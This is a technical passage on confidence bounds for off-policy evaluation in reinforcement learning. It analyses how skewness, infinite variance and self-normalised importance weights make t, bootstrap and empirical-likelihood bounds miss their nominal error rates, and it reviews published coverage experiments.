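Thomas and colleagues illustrated their lower bounds with draws from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose mean is 100. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 draws and repeated this 100,000 times. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the sample size grew. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% at all sample sizes, and their exact bound never failed.

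The t result matches what the expansion predicts. This distribution has a skewness of 1.41, and with the second term included, the lower bound should fail about 2.5% of the time at n = 20 and 4.7% at n = 2,000. By the 121γ² rule, the error rate comes within one percentage point of δ at 242 draws. Thomas and colleagues did not plot an upper bound, but for the same draws the formula predicts that it would fail about 9.5% of the time at n = 20. The t-test is therefore cautious for the lower bound here, but would fail too often as an upper bound on a cost.

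BCa did slightly less well when Thomas repeated the simulation in his thesis with more trials (a million) and samples as small as 5. Its error rate was above 5%, though close to it over most of the range, so its bounds were slightly overconfident.

The gamma distribution is a plausible stand-in for importance-weighted returns only when the weights are very mild, although both texts describe its heavy upper tail as similar to that of such returns. The one-step example above has seven times the skewness of the gamma distribution, which also lacks the cluster of near-zero values that Thomas found in his gridworld. The simulation is therefore good evidence about the direction of the t bound's error but weak evidence that BCa holds its level with large importance weights.

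### How skewness grows with the length of an episode

Suppose each step offers two actions. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Each step then multiplies the importance weight by 1.6 or 0.4. These ratios are closer to 1 than the 1.8 and 0.2 in the earlier 20-step example, and few people would call the two policies very different.

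The steps are independent, so each moment of the weight over T steps is the one-step moment raised to the power T. The mean of the squared ratio for one step is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, and the mean of the cubed ratio is (1.6³ + 0.4³)/2 = 2.08. The weight therefore has a variance of 1.36ᵀ − 1 and a third central moment of 2.08ᵀ − 3·1.36ᵀ + 2. Dividing the third central moment by the variance to the power 3/2 gives γ. For simplicity, the table assumes that every episode has the same return, so X is as skewed as the weight.

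| Steps | Skewness γ | Episodes for a one-point error (121γ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 29,000 |
| 20 | 227 | 6.2 million |
| 30 | 3,410 | 1.4 billion |

Once an episode is more than a few steps long, each additional step multiplies γ by about 1.31 and the number of episodes needed by about 1.72. Lengthening episodes from 10 steps to 20 therefore multiplies the number needed by about 200.

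For 20 steps and a log of 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a shift of 25 percentage points. This figure is not a reliable estimate, because Hoglund's condition for trusting the first term requires n well above 42,000 here. But it does show that the nominal error rate of t bounds from such a log is not meaningful.

### When the variance is infinite

In the earlier example of continuous actions, both policies drew from normal distributions with the same mean, and the weights had infinite variance once the new policy's variance σ_e² was at least twice the old policy's σ_b². That threshold comes from the integral

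E_b[w²] = ∫ π_e(a)² / π_b(a) da.

With a measured from the common mean, the integrand is proportional to exp(−a²/σ_e² + a²/(2σ_b²)). It shrinks for large a only if σ_e² is less than 2σ_b². Otherwise the integral and the variance of X are infinite, unless the return vanishes for extreme actions.

The same calculation for higher powers shows that the kth moment is finite only if σ_e²/σ_b² is below k/(k − 1). Skewness needs the third moment, so it exists only for ratios below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2, the central limit theorem still holds and the t bound's error rate approaches δ, but γ is infinite, so neither the expansion nor the 121γ² rule gives the rate of convergence. *Uniform Coverage Bounds for Confidence Intervals and Berry-Esseen Theorems for Edgeworth Expansion* (Hall and Jing, 1995) derives bounds on the coverage error that hold over whole classes of distributions. Its result for the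 normal approximation needs finite third moments, and its faster rate for skewness-corrected intervals needs smooth distributions with finite fourth moments (here, a ratio below 4/3). An exploratory new policy with 1.6 times the old variance satisfies neither condition.

When σ_e²/σ_b² exceeds 2, s does not converge as n grows. With σ_e² = 3σ_b², it grows roughly as the sixth root of n, so a hundred times as many episodes shrink s/√n by a factor of about 4.6 instead of the usual 10. The average still converges to the true mean, but its distribution does not become normal.

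The bootstrap fails when the variance is infinite, even though it doesn't assume a normal average. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved this for variables whose averages, suitably scaled, converge to a stable law, one of a family of limits that replace the normal distribution when tails are heavy. Normal-policy weights with a variance ratio above 2 are such variables. The bootstrap distribution of their average has a limit that is itself random, so two testers with enormous logs from the same process would get different bootstrap distributions, and more data would not make those distributions converge. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, gave a second proof.

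A bootstrap resample of n episodes leaves out the largest logged value about 37% of the time, includes it once about 37% of the time, and includes it twice or more about 26% of the time. This hardly matters when the variance is finite and n is large, because no single value moves the average by a noticeable part of its standard error. But when the variance is infinite, the largest value is about as big as the whole random fluctuation of the sum, so the spread of the resampled averages reflects the few extreme episodes that happen to be in the log. *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) makes the general point that when the bootstrap distribution fails to converge in probability, a small number of extreme sample values determine how it behaves.

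A ratio of exactly 2 is a borderline case in which the variance is infinite, but the average still has a normal limit under a slightly different scaling. Policy design should not rely on this exception. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) mention another example, Student's t with two degrees of freedom.

When importance-weighted returns have infinite variance, drawing resamples smaller than the logged dataset can restore the bootstrap's consistency. However, Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) point out in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that this gives much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap. The extra width removes much of the appeal of an approximate bound.

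Whether the variance is finite also matters less in practice than in theory. In the 20-step example above, the weights cannot exceed about 12,100, and their variance is 468. Until the log contains a fair number of the largest weights, its average still depends on a few extreme episodes, as it would if the variance were infinite.

### How fast each method improves

If the variance and the next few moments are finite, the error rates of all these bounds approach δ as the sample size n grows. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) compares how quickly this happens in an appendix. The coverage error of the t interval is of order 1/√n, while bootstrap methods can reach orders between 1/√n and 1/n^(3/2), depending on the kind of bootstrap and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. For an average, the expansion gives the order of each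 method's error.

To first order, an upper bound with the right error rate would have the form X̄ + (s/√n)·y, with

y = z + γ(2z² + 1)/(6√n).

Student's t uses y = z, apart from smaller terms, so it omits the whole correction. The percentile bootstrap reproduces the skewness of the average itself, which gives y = z + γ(z² − 1)/(6√n). At δ = 0.05, the added term is only 27% of the required correction, because the percentile method does not account for the correlation between the sample average and the sample standard deviation. The error rate of its upper bound still exceeds δ by about 8γ/√n percentage points.

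BCa adds the part of the skewness correction that the percentile bootstrap misses. For an average, its bias constant z0 and acceleration a are both close to γ/(6√n) in large samples. In the formula for the adjusted quantile, they add 2·z0 + a·z², which equals γ(z² + 2)/(6√n). Adding this to the percentile bootstrap's γ(z² − 1)/(6√n) gives γ(2z² + 1)/(6√n), which cancels the first-order error and leaves an error of order 1/n.

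| Method | First-order error of a one-sided bound, δ = 0.05 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 11γ/√n points | 1/√n |
| Percentile bootstrap | 8γ/√n points | 1/√n |
| BCa | none | 1/n |
| Wild bootstrap with random signs | 11γ/√n points | 1/√n |

The last row covers the method Chandak and colleagues chose for environments that change over time. They fit a trend to the weighted returns of past episodes and use it to forecast the new policy's performance. The wild bootstrap then creates artificial data by randomly flipping the sign of each episode's deviation from the trend, which suits data whose spread differs between episodes. But a deviation with a random sign is symmetric, so its third moment is zero. Chandak and colleagues list a zero third moment among the properties of their random signs. The artificial data therefore have none of the skewness that causes the one-sided error. If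 the trend is flat, the first-order error is the same as for Student's t.

In the harmful-actions example with 301 episodes, the t bound and the percentile bound both fail in 19.6% of logs. BCa fails only in the 4.9% of logs with no harmful episodes, because it raises the bound enough to hold in logs with one. With 100 episodes, BCa has no advantage, and all three bounds fail in 36.6% of logs.

A rate of 1/n also says nothing about the constant in front. For BCa that constant depends on γ² and on higher moments, so the error becomes small only when n is large compared with γ². With γ = 227 this means far more than 50,000 episodes. BCa must also estimate the skewness from the log, and a log without the rare episodes makes it look much smaller than it is. (All of this concerns the plain average X̄. Self-normalised estimates have a bias of their own, which the next section covers.)

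### When a lower bound on return is the unsafe one

The t lower bound is conservative only because X usually has positive skewness γ. If γ is negative, the effects of skewness in the two formulas reverse, and the lower bound fails too often. Thomas and colleagues knew that the conservatism they saw was "not a real guarantee", and several ordinary choices can eliminate it.

Allowing negative returns is the simplest way to produce the same failure in a lower bound on return. If a designer records the harm in the first example as a reward of −1, a harmful episode has X = −10 and every other episode has X = 0. The lower bound on this return is the negative of the upper bound on the cost, so it fails in the same 36.6% of logs. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to between 0 and 1 because their exact bound requires nonnegative values. The formula for Student's t can be applied to negative values,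 so a tester who switches to it may well drop the rescaling as unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues, for example, allow rewards of either sign.

Subtracting a baseline can have the same effect even when every return is positive. Suppose the two policies are the same as in the first example, but the rare action earns 0.1, the usual action earns 0.52, and a policy needs an expected return of at least 0.5 to pass. The new policy's expected return is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.478, so it should fail.

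In the first case, the tester weights the raw returns. X is 1 for the rare action and 0.473 for the usual one. Because the rare value is higher, the skewness is positive. If a log of 100 episodes doesn't contain the rare action, L is 0.473, which is below the true value, and the test rejects the policy. L exceeds 0.5 only if at least 11 of the episodes contain the rare action, which practically never happens.

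A second tester subtracts 0.5 from each return before weighting it and checks whether the lower bound is above 0. The rare action now gives 10 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −4 and the usual action gives about +0.018. The rare value is the lower one, so the skewness is −9.85. In a log without the rare action, every X is +0.018, so s is 0 and L is +0.018. The test approves the policy in 36.6% of logs. The policies, the log and the threshold are unchanged. The error would not have occurred if this tester had weighted the raw returns and subtracted 0.5 from the finished bound.

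A less dangerous difference is (w − 1)·G, the weighted return minus the plain return, which a tester can use to compare the new policy with the old one on the same episodes. When G is between 0 and 1, this difference is never below −1 but can be very large if w is large. Any extreme values are therefore high, so the lower bound tends to stay cautious.

Scaling returns to between 0 and 1 helps but doesn't guarantee positive skewness. In the first example, define the return as 1 − C. A harmful episode has a return of 0, so X is 0 despite its weight of 10, while every other episode has X = 0.909. The rare value is again the lower one. A log without harm gives L = 0.909, which is above the true expected return of 0.9, so this lower bound also fails in 36.6% of logs. It misses by only 0.009, whereas the upper bound on cost missed by 0.1. Reflection, a method discussed later, uses that difference.

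Some tests need both a lower and an upper bound. Chandak and colleagues approve a new policy only if its lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the performance of the current safe policy, and they allot half of the permitted error to each bound. If other policies produced part of the log, the safe policy's estimate also depends on importance weights. Positive skewness then makes the new policy's lower bound conservative, but it also makes the safe policy's upper bound too low, which makes it easier for the new policy to pass.

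## The bias of self-normalised weights toward the old policy

In the last example with a rare action, subtracting a baseline before weighting made a safe lower bound unsafe. The self-normalised estimate, Σw_i·G_i / Σw_i, in effect subtracts its own baseline. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the estimate, so the choice of baseline makes no difference, and neither does the choice between G and 1 − C. Keeping returns above zero therefore no longer makes the lower bound cautious. Unlike the plain average X̄, the self-normalised estimate is also biased, and in small logs the bias usually pulls it toward the old policy's performance.

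The reason for this bias is clearest with a single episode, where the weight cancels and the estimate w₁·G₁ / w₁ equals G₁. The old policy produced that episode, so the average of this estimate over many such logs is the old policy's expected return. The weight has no effect because self-normalised weights only determine how much each episode counts relative to the others.

The same rare-action example shows how the estimate changes as the log grows. The rare action returns 0.1 and the usual action returns 0.52, so the expected return is 0.516 under the old policy and 0.478 under the new one.

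| Episodes | Mean of X̄ | Mean of the self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.498 |
| 100 | 0.478 | 0.481 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

At 100 episodes, the estimate is on average only 0.003 too high, but 36.6% of the logs lack the rare action. Every return in those logs is 0.52, so the estimate is also 0.52. Because the returns do not vary, Student's t and the bootstrap both give L = 0.52. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the test approves a policy that should fail. With X̄, the same logs gave L = 0.473, and the test rejected the policy.

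### Why resampling does not reveal the bias

The bootstrap treats the log as if it were the whole population and estimates the bias as the average of the resampled estimates minus the estimate from the log itself. Suppose a log of 100 episodes contains the rare action once, which matches the old policy's true rate of 1%. The log's estimate is 0.478 and the resampled estimates average 0.481, so the bootstrap estimate of the bias is 0.003, which is correct.

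If the log lacks the rare action, every resample gives 0.52, so the bootstrap estimate of the bias is zero even though the estimate is 0.042 too high. BCa's constant z0 has the same limitation because it is calculated by comparing the resampled estimates with the log's estimate, not the true value. Resampling can detect the bias only when the log contains enough of the high-weight episodes, and the bias is usually small in that case.

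### How long the bias lasts

In large logs the bias is approximately

−Cov_e(w, G) / n,

where the covariance is taken over episodes that the new policy would produce. If the episodes with the largest weights have low returns, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. In the example the covariance is −0.34, which gives the right bias at 100 episodes but overstates it at 10.

The covariance can be very large when episodes are long. In the first 20-step example, where the new policy chooses action A with probability 0.9, episodes produced by the new policy have an average weight of about 20,000, so the bias may remain noticeable until n is well above 20,000.

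Thomas saw this bias in the harder gridworld pair, where the old policy's value is 0.90 and the new one's is 0.97. After four million episodes, the self-normalised estimates had moved little from 0.90 toward 0.97. That error is safe in a return test because it makes the new policy look worse than it is.

He also tried a pair in which the new policy is slightly worse, with a value of 0.97 compared with 0.98 for the old policy. The old policy rarely departs from its usual actions, so an episode with a few departures gets a very large weight. Going from one episode to 10,000 reduced the mean squared error only to a quarter of its starting value. The mean squared error of an unbiased average with finite variance would have fallen by a factor of 10,000.

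If the old policy never takes some action that the new policy takes, the bias persists however large the log is. In Thomas's example, the new policy chooses with equal probability between outcomes worth 0 and 1, while the old policy always produces the outcome worth 1. The new policy's true value is 0.5, but every logged return is 1, so the self-normalised estimate is always 1. The mean of X̄ is 0.5. With nonnegative returns, missing actions can only lower the mean of X̄, and self-normalising removes this protection against overestimation.

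### The gridworld tests of BCa

Thomas tested BCa with a self-normalised estimate called consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling, or CWPDIS. It estimates the reward at each step separately and adds up the results:

Σ_t [ Σ_i w_{i,t}·R_{i,t} / Σ_i w_{i,t} ].

Here R_{i,t} is the reward of episode i at step t, and w_{i,t} is the product of the probability ratios up to that step. Thomas also discounts later rewards and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. For one pair of policies with rewards spread across the episode, CWPDIS had about a quarter of the mean squared error of the ordinary self-normalised estimate. But with only one episode, the weights still cancel at every step.

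He computed lower bounds at δ = 0.05 from logs of up to 10,000 episodes, with 100 trials at each size. In the three pairs where the new policy is better than the old, BCa with CWPDIS had an error rate of roughly 5%. With only 100 trials, a method with a true error rate of 5% can easily show anything from 1% to 10%.

In the two pairs where the new policy is worse, the error rate was "significantly too large" in small logs. Thomas plotted these rates but did not tabulate them. The vertical axis runs to 0.3 for one pair and 1 for the other, compared with 0.15 for the pairs where the new policy is better. With more episodes, the error rates fell to about those of the t and BCa bounds on plain weighted returns.

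The worse of the two cases used data from a policy worth 0.97 to evaluate one worth 0.90. In small logs, even the average of the 100 lower bounds was above the true value. Thomas attributes this mainly to the bias toward 0.97, and only partly to the heavy upper tail that also affects BCa on ordinary skewed data. In the other case, the new policy was worse by only about 0.001, so a bound could be wrong by a trivial amount and still count as an error. That pair therefore gives little information about how large the errors are.

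### The severe error rate

Thomas calls this behaviour "concerning" but "not damning". He argues that a tester usually wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one. If the new policy is better, a lower bound on the old policy's value is also a lower bound on the new one's. If the new policy is worse, the bias pulls L toward the old policy's value, but L should seldom exceed that value, so the test should seldom declare an improvement.

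To measure this, he counted only the bounds that exceeded both policies' true values, and called their share the severe error rate. This rate remained "reasonable" in both pairs where the ordinary error rate was far too high.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, defend the weighted doubly robust estimator in the same way. It combines self-normalised weights at each step with a learned model of the environment to reduce variance. They acknowledge that the estimator is biased toward the old policy's value in small logs, and that this is a problem for general evaluation when the old policy is better. But they call the bias "harmless" for deciding whether the new policy is an improvement.

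The size of this bias depends on the model. If the model's predictions for the new policy were exact, the correction would remove the bias even with one episode, whereas an uninformative model would leave all of it. A model learned from the old policy's data is likely to be least accurate for the actions that the old policy rarely took, which matter most here.

Hanna and colleagues measured error rates near or below 5%, except with extremely little data, but their experiments barely test the defence. In their Mountain Car problem, the old policy acts at random and the new one reaches the goal in about 35 steps, so the bias makes the lower bound more conservative. In their other problem, both policies add random noise to the same hand-written controller and the old one adds more, so the new policy is probably better there too.

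The defence does not cover a fixed safety threshold below the old policy's return. Suppose the old policy is worth 0.97, the new one is worth 0.90, and a policy needs at least 0.93 to be acceptable. A lower bound of 0.95 wrongly approves the new policy, but it does not count as a severe error because it is below 0.97. An organisation might set such a threshold if it would accept a small loss of performance for a policy that is cheaper to run. Thomas's definition of a safe algorithm lets the user choose the threshold, so a low severe error rate does not establish safety in his sense.

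The same problem arises with a cost limit that the old policy meets and the new one breaks. If the old policy's expected cost is 0.03, the new policy's is 0.08 and the limit is 0.05, the bias pulls the estimate down toward 0.03. If the upper bound is then 0.04, the test approves a policy that breaks the limit. The corresponding severe error rate for costs would not count this mistake either, because the bound is above the old policy's cost. Cost tests are usually run to enforce such a limit, so the defence offers little help there.

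Even for the question of improvement, the defence can fail, because a small log only tends to pull the estimate toward the old policy's value. If the log lacks a rare action, the estimate reflects how the new policy performs on the actions the log contains, and that can be better than the old policy's overall performance.

Consider three actions with these probabilities and returns:

| Action | Old policy | New policy | Return |
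|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| B | 49% | 70% | 0.6 |
| C | 1% | 20% | 0 |

The old policy's expected return is 0.544 and the new one's is 0.47. Action C is absent from 36.6% of 100-episode logs. In those logs, the estimate is close to 0.47/0.8, or 0.59, and the bootstrap lower bound is about 0.58. That bound is above both policies' true values, so the test wrongly declares an improvement in more than a third of logs. The new policy chooses better among the common actions but takes a rare harmful one far too often, which is a plausible way for an update to go wrong.

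For logs from several old policies, the choice of method in Thomas's guide depends on whether the user can accept a bound that may hold only for the best policy in the log. A company may have withdrawn a policy that performed well, and that policy's logged data can make a candidate look better than the current policy. If such a bound is unacceptable, the guide recommends BCa on estimates that are not self-normalised. This removes the bias but not the errors from skewness. Some newer finite-sample bounds instead account for the bias directly.

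### Kernel-weighted estimates

The ordinary self-normalised estimate divides every weight by the average weight in the whole log. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2022) instead divides each weight by an average over similar situations. A kernel, a function whose value falls with distance, determines how much each neighbour counts, and a bandwidth sets how far the neighbourhood extends.

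This estimate equals the ordinary self-normalised estimate when the bandwidth is very wide. When the bandwidth is very narrow, each weight is divided only by itself, so the estimate is the plain average of the logged returns. That average estimates the old policy's value however many episodes are logged, as the ordinary estimate does with one episode. Spear and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the new policy's value if its bandwidth shrinks slowly enough as the data grow.

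They tested both estimates on one-step problems built from ten classification data sets. A policy earned 1 for choosing the correct label and 0 otherwise, and they flipped each reward with probability 0.1. They also measured how often bootstrap intervals contained the new policy's true value. The table gives results for the ordinary self-normalised estimate, using new policies trained to maximise such an estimate. The results are grouped by the gap between the old and new policies' true performance. "Wrong" weights are computed from incorrect probabilities for the old policy.

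| Data set | Weights | Gap up to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| micro-mass | correct | 48% | 34% | 17% |
| page-blocks | correct | 48% | 67% | 96% |
| arrhythmia | wrong | 62% | 40% | 7% |
| optdigits | wrong | 6% | 55% | 44% |

Coverage falls as the policies become more different in some data sets and rises in others. The kernel version was often more accurate when the weights were wrong, but sometimes had much worse coverage. On the pendigits data set of handwritten digits, its intervals almost never contained the true value for policies trained with plain importance weights, while the ordinary version's coverage ranged from 9% to 60%. The kernel version's lower coverage there would be consistent with a stronger bias toward the logged return.

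The evidence about the bias itself is weak, however. Each coverage figure is based on ten test sets per setting. The gaps are absolute differences, so the results do not distinguish new policies that are worse from those that are better. Coverage was only 6% on page-blocks in settings where the two policies performed equally well and the weights were correct. Bias toward the old policy's value cannot explain this, because the two values are the same. One possible cause is the reward flipping, which would shift every estimate if the true values were calculated without it.

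## What coverage experiments have found

To measure a bound's real error rate, researchers usually build a simulator and run the new policy in it many thousands of times to find the policy's true value. Then they generate a log with the old policy, compute a bound from it, and record whether the bound falls on the wrong side of the true value. They repeat this with new logs and estimate the error rate as the share of bounds that were wrong.

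For one-step problems, researchers can use a labelled classification data set instead of a simulator, as Spear and colleagues did. They had the old policy choose labels and recorded only the rewards for those choices, which gave them a realistic log. Because they knew every correct label, they could calculate exactly what reward the new policy would have received.

### How many trials a study needs

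An error rate measured over m independent trials has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/m), where r is the real error rate. The last column of the table gives the highest real error rate at which a study would have at least a 5% chance of recording no errors.

| Trials | Standard error if the real rate is 5% | Highest rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 points | 11% |
| 50 | 3.1 points | 6% |
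| 100 | 2.2 points | 3% |
| 400 | 1.1 points | 0.7% |
| 2,400 | 0.4 points | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.03% |

Many published studies use 100 trials, which is enough to expose a bound that fails 30% of the time but not one that fails 10% of the time. A bound with a real error rate of 10% would show seven errors or fewer in about a fifth of such studies. Chance can also make error rates look too high. If a plot has 50 independent points and every real rate is 5%, one or two points will probably be at 10% or higher.

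Comparisons between methods can be more precise than the individual rates because Hanna and colleagues computed every method's bound on the same simulated logs, so an unusual log affected all the methods. They also left wrong bounds out of their averages. A lower bound is wrong when it is too high, so including the wrong ones would raise the average and make an unreliable method look tighter than it is.

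### Lower bounds on return

Thomas tested lower bounds with δ = 0.05 on a gridworld, Mountain Car and a digital marketing problem. He used logs of 10 to 10,000 episodes and ran 100 trials at each size. Apart from the self-normalised tests described in the previous section, most of his bounds used an unbiased estimate. This estimate weights each reward by the probability ratios up to that step and rescales the total so that it cannot be negative.

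In the gridworld, Student's t and BCa both had error rates of about 5% for all five pairs of policies, and BCa gave the tighter bound in every case. The exact bounds had error rates close to zero, but three of the four standard exact bounds were uninformative because they never rose above zero.

Those five pairs leave out the hardest pair in the thesis, for which even four million episodes were too few. For that pair, a lower bound would have looked excellent, but an upper bound computed from the same logs would nearly always have been wrong.

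In the Mountain Car test, the old policy took 28 steps on average to reach the goal and the new one took 7. Each step repeated the chosen action for 20 steps of the standard problem, which kept the episodes short. Thomas describes the error rates as similar to those in the gridworld.

For the marketing test, Thomas used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. At each of ten visits, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement. Visitors clicked during 0.43% of visits under the old policy and 0.50% under the new one. He reports that BCa and t again gave tighter bounds than the exact methods.

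In the marketing problem, the measured error rate depends heavily on whether a study checks lower or upper bounds. If clicks are independent, about 65% of logs with ten users contain no click. As in the example of harmful actions, the t and bootstrap bounds from such a log are all zero, which is always a correct lower bound and always too low as an upper bound. A study of lower bounds would count these logs as successes, while a study of upper bounds would report an error rate of at least 65%.

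Hanna and colleagues compared two new methods, bootstrapping a learned model and bootstrapping the weighted doubly robust estimator, with BCa bounds based on importance sampling. They ran 400 trials at each log size in Mountain Car and 100 in CliffWorld, where a point moves through a continuous space and must avoid cliffs. They calculated the true values from a million simulated episodes and used 2,000 bootstrap resamples for each 95% lower bound. The two new methods had error rates well below 5% in Mountain Car, and they report roughly nominal rates in CliffWorld.

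CliffWorld is a mild test of importance weights because the old policy's actions have larger variance than the new policy's, which puts a fixed upper limit on the probability ratio at each step. It does not test the opposite case, where the infinite variance described earlier arises.

One of the CliffWorld methods used a model that could not represent the true physics, however much data it had. Its error rate was low because the bias happened to be downward, so its lower bound settled well below the true value. An equally large upward bias would have made the bound settle above the true value, and the error rate would have approached 100% as the log grew. A low error rate in one problem therefore does not show that a biased estimate is safe in another.

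### Very small logs and unscaled returns

Hanna and colleagues note that every method can exceed a 5% error rate when the log has only two episodes. For example, when the percentile bootstrap is applied to an average of two values, a quarter of the resamples contain two copies of the lower value, so the 5th percentile is that value. The lower bound is wrong whenever both logged values exceed the true mean, which happens in 25% of logs if the distribution is symmetric.

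Strong positive skewness hides the problem. If only one value in five exceeds the mean, both values in a two-episode log exceed it 4% of the time, so the bound appears to meet its 5% target. That result comes from the shape of the distribution and does not show that a bootstrap of two episodes has measured the uncertainty.

In preliminary runs, Hanna and colleagues found that bootstrap bounds on importance-weighted returns were overconfident unless they first scaled the returns to between 0 and 1. They do not give an error rate for these runs, but they scaled the returns in all their later experiments and call scaling important for using the methods safely.

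The finding agrees with the reversal predicted earlier for negative returns. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, so a 100-step episode has a return of −100. The new policy's true value is about −35. Most importance weights are close to zero, so most weighted returns are too, and on this scale zero is better than any policy can achieve. A log without a large weight therefore gives an average near zero and a small standard deviation, which put the lower bound far above −35. After scaling, zero corresponds to the worst possible performance, so the same log gives a cautious bound.

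### False approvals during policy improvement

As mentioned earlier, Thomas and colleagues found no false approvals in the gridworld or the marketing problem when they tested repeated policy improvement, and a rate below 0.6% in Mountain Car. They ran 100 trials each in the gridworld and Mountain Car but only 10 in marketing. Ten trials without an error don't rule out a false approval rate as high as a quarter.

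The Mountain Car figure must be a rate per test, not per trial, because 100 trials cannot produce a nonzero rate below 1%. The algorithm tested a candidate after every 50 episodes, so a run of 900 episodes had 18 tests. If each test had a 0.6% chance of a false approval, up to about 10% of runs would contain at least one.

The false approval rate also depends on how often the search proposes a bad candidate. Suppose 3% of candidates are worse than the threshold and the bound wrongly approves 20% of those. The false approval rate is then 0.03 × 0.20, or 0.6%, even though the bound fails on those candidates four times as often as it should. Bad candidates were probably rare in Mountain Car, because the starting policy left a lot of room for improvement and, with 5,000 episodes, all the methods moved straight to an optimal policy.

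Thomas and colleagues give the same 0.6% ceiling for the exact bound, Student's t and BCa. These methods had different error rates in their gamma simulation, but the false approval counts behind the ceiling were too low to reveal the difference.

### Two-sided intervals and the largest weight

The clearest evidence of undercoverage comes from one-step problems. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2020) compared three two-sided 95% intervals for a new policy's value. The first was the usual normal interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is almost the same as a t interval when the log is large. The second used empirical likelihood, a method based on which distributions could plausibly have produced the log. The third was a very cautious interval, computed by randomly rounding each weighted reward to zero or the maximum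 and then applying an exact binomial calculation.

They first simulated 10,000 environments and plotted coverage against n/w_max, the number of logged episodes divided by the largest possible weight, for values from about 0.1 to 1,000. They describe the normal interval's undercoverage as "chronic", while the empirical likelihood interval's coverage was at least 95% across this range. With 10,000 simulations, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

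The ratio n/w_max is a natural scale because the weights have a mean of 1, so an episode with weight w_max has a probability of at most 1/w_max. If n equals w_max, at least about 37% of logs contain no such episode, and if n is a tenth of w_max, at least 90% contain none. The share of logs with no such episode can fall to 5% only once the ratio reaches about 3.

For some values of the ratio, the normal interval was both less reliable and wider on average than the empirical likelihood interval. The earlier example of harmful actions shows how this can happen. With 100 episodes, the interval has zero width if the log contains no harmful episodes, a width of 0.39 if it contains one, and a width of 0.55 if it contains two. The interval is too narrow when the log lacks these rare episodes and wide when it contains them, so multiplying every width by the same factor would not solve the problem.

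Karampatziakis and colleagues then used 40 classification data sets, with 60 evaluations of each, for a total of 2,400 intervals.

| Interval | Coverage | Median width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Binomial | 99.6% | 2.89 |

The normal interval's error rate was 8.8% instead of the nominal 5%. The 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from 90.0% to 92.3%. This calculation treats all 2,400 results as independent, although evaluations of the same data set share examples.

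This setup may overstate the normal interval's coverage. For each data set, the researchers seem to have kept the test examples fixed and redrawn only the old policy's choices. The interval also allows for variation in the examples, which should have made it wider and raised its coverage in this test. The average can also hide very low coverage on a few data sets. Coverage of 95% on 36 data sets and 57% on the other four would also average 91.2%.

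### Smaller nominal error rates

Empirical likelihood did worse in a later comparison. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) tested lower bounds on a simulated one-step problem with 10,000 episodes. The effective sample size was 655, which they call a moderate mismatch between the policies. They generated 100 logs for each value of δ.

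The empirical likelihood bound was on average very close to the true value, but it varied so much between logs that its coverage fell below 1 − δ when δ was small. Kuzborskij and colleagues plot the shortfall but don't state its size in their discussion. With 100 logs and δ = 0.01, a bound with exactly 99% coverage would be expected to fail once, and it would fail three or more times in 8% of such experiments. A shortfall of one or two percentage points at that δ would therefore be weak evidence of undercoverage, but a larger one would be hard to attribute to chance.

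This result is compatible with the 97.5% coverage that Karampatziakis and colleagues found. They tested a two-sided interval at a single nominal level of 95%, while Kuzborskij and colleagues tested only the lower bound, at many levels. An asymptotic method can have coverage within one or two percentage points of nominal at every level and still have twice the nominal error rate when δ is 0.01. The two groups also used different problems, so δ may not fully explain the difference in their results.

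The other four bounds in the comparison, all designed to hold at finite sample sizes, were below the true value in all 100 logs at every δ, even when the user allowed an error rate of 50%. This shows that they were very loose.

When a bound has that much slack, a coverage experiment cannot show whether the bound's proof is correct. Kuzborskij and colleagues later found a mistake in the original proof of their bound that their experiments had not revealed. They corrected the proof by adding an assumption about the rewards and replacing one term with a slightly more conservative one, and their experimental results did not change.

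They also used each bound to choose among three policies on eight real data sets. Choosing with empirical likelihood led to average rewards between 0.21 and 0.71, while their own bound led to 0.90 or 0.91. They think undercoverage is the likely reason for the lower rewards. A bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, by contrast, was too loose to choose any policy on seven of the eight data sets. On two data sets, every bound was uninformative at δ = 0.01, so they raised δ to 0.05 to get usable results. A safety tester who raises δ after seeing the data loses the guarantee that either value would have given.

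### Intervals that use synthetic episodes

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model on logged episodes and uses it to simulate the new policy. One of its methods, DR-PPI, averages the simulated returns and then corrects the average with importance-weighted returns from the log. Like the t-test, DR-PPI uses a normal approximation for its interval. A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a single starting state.

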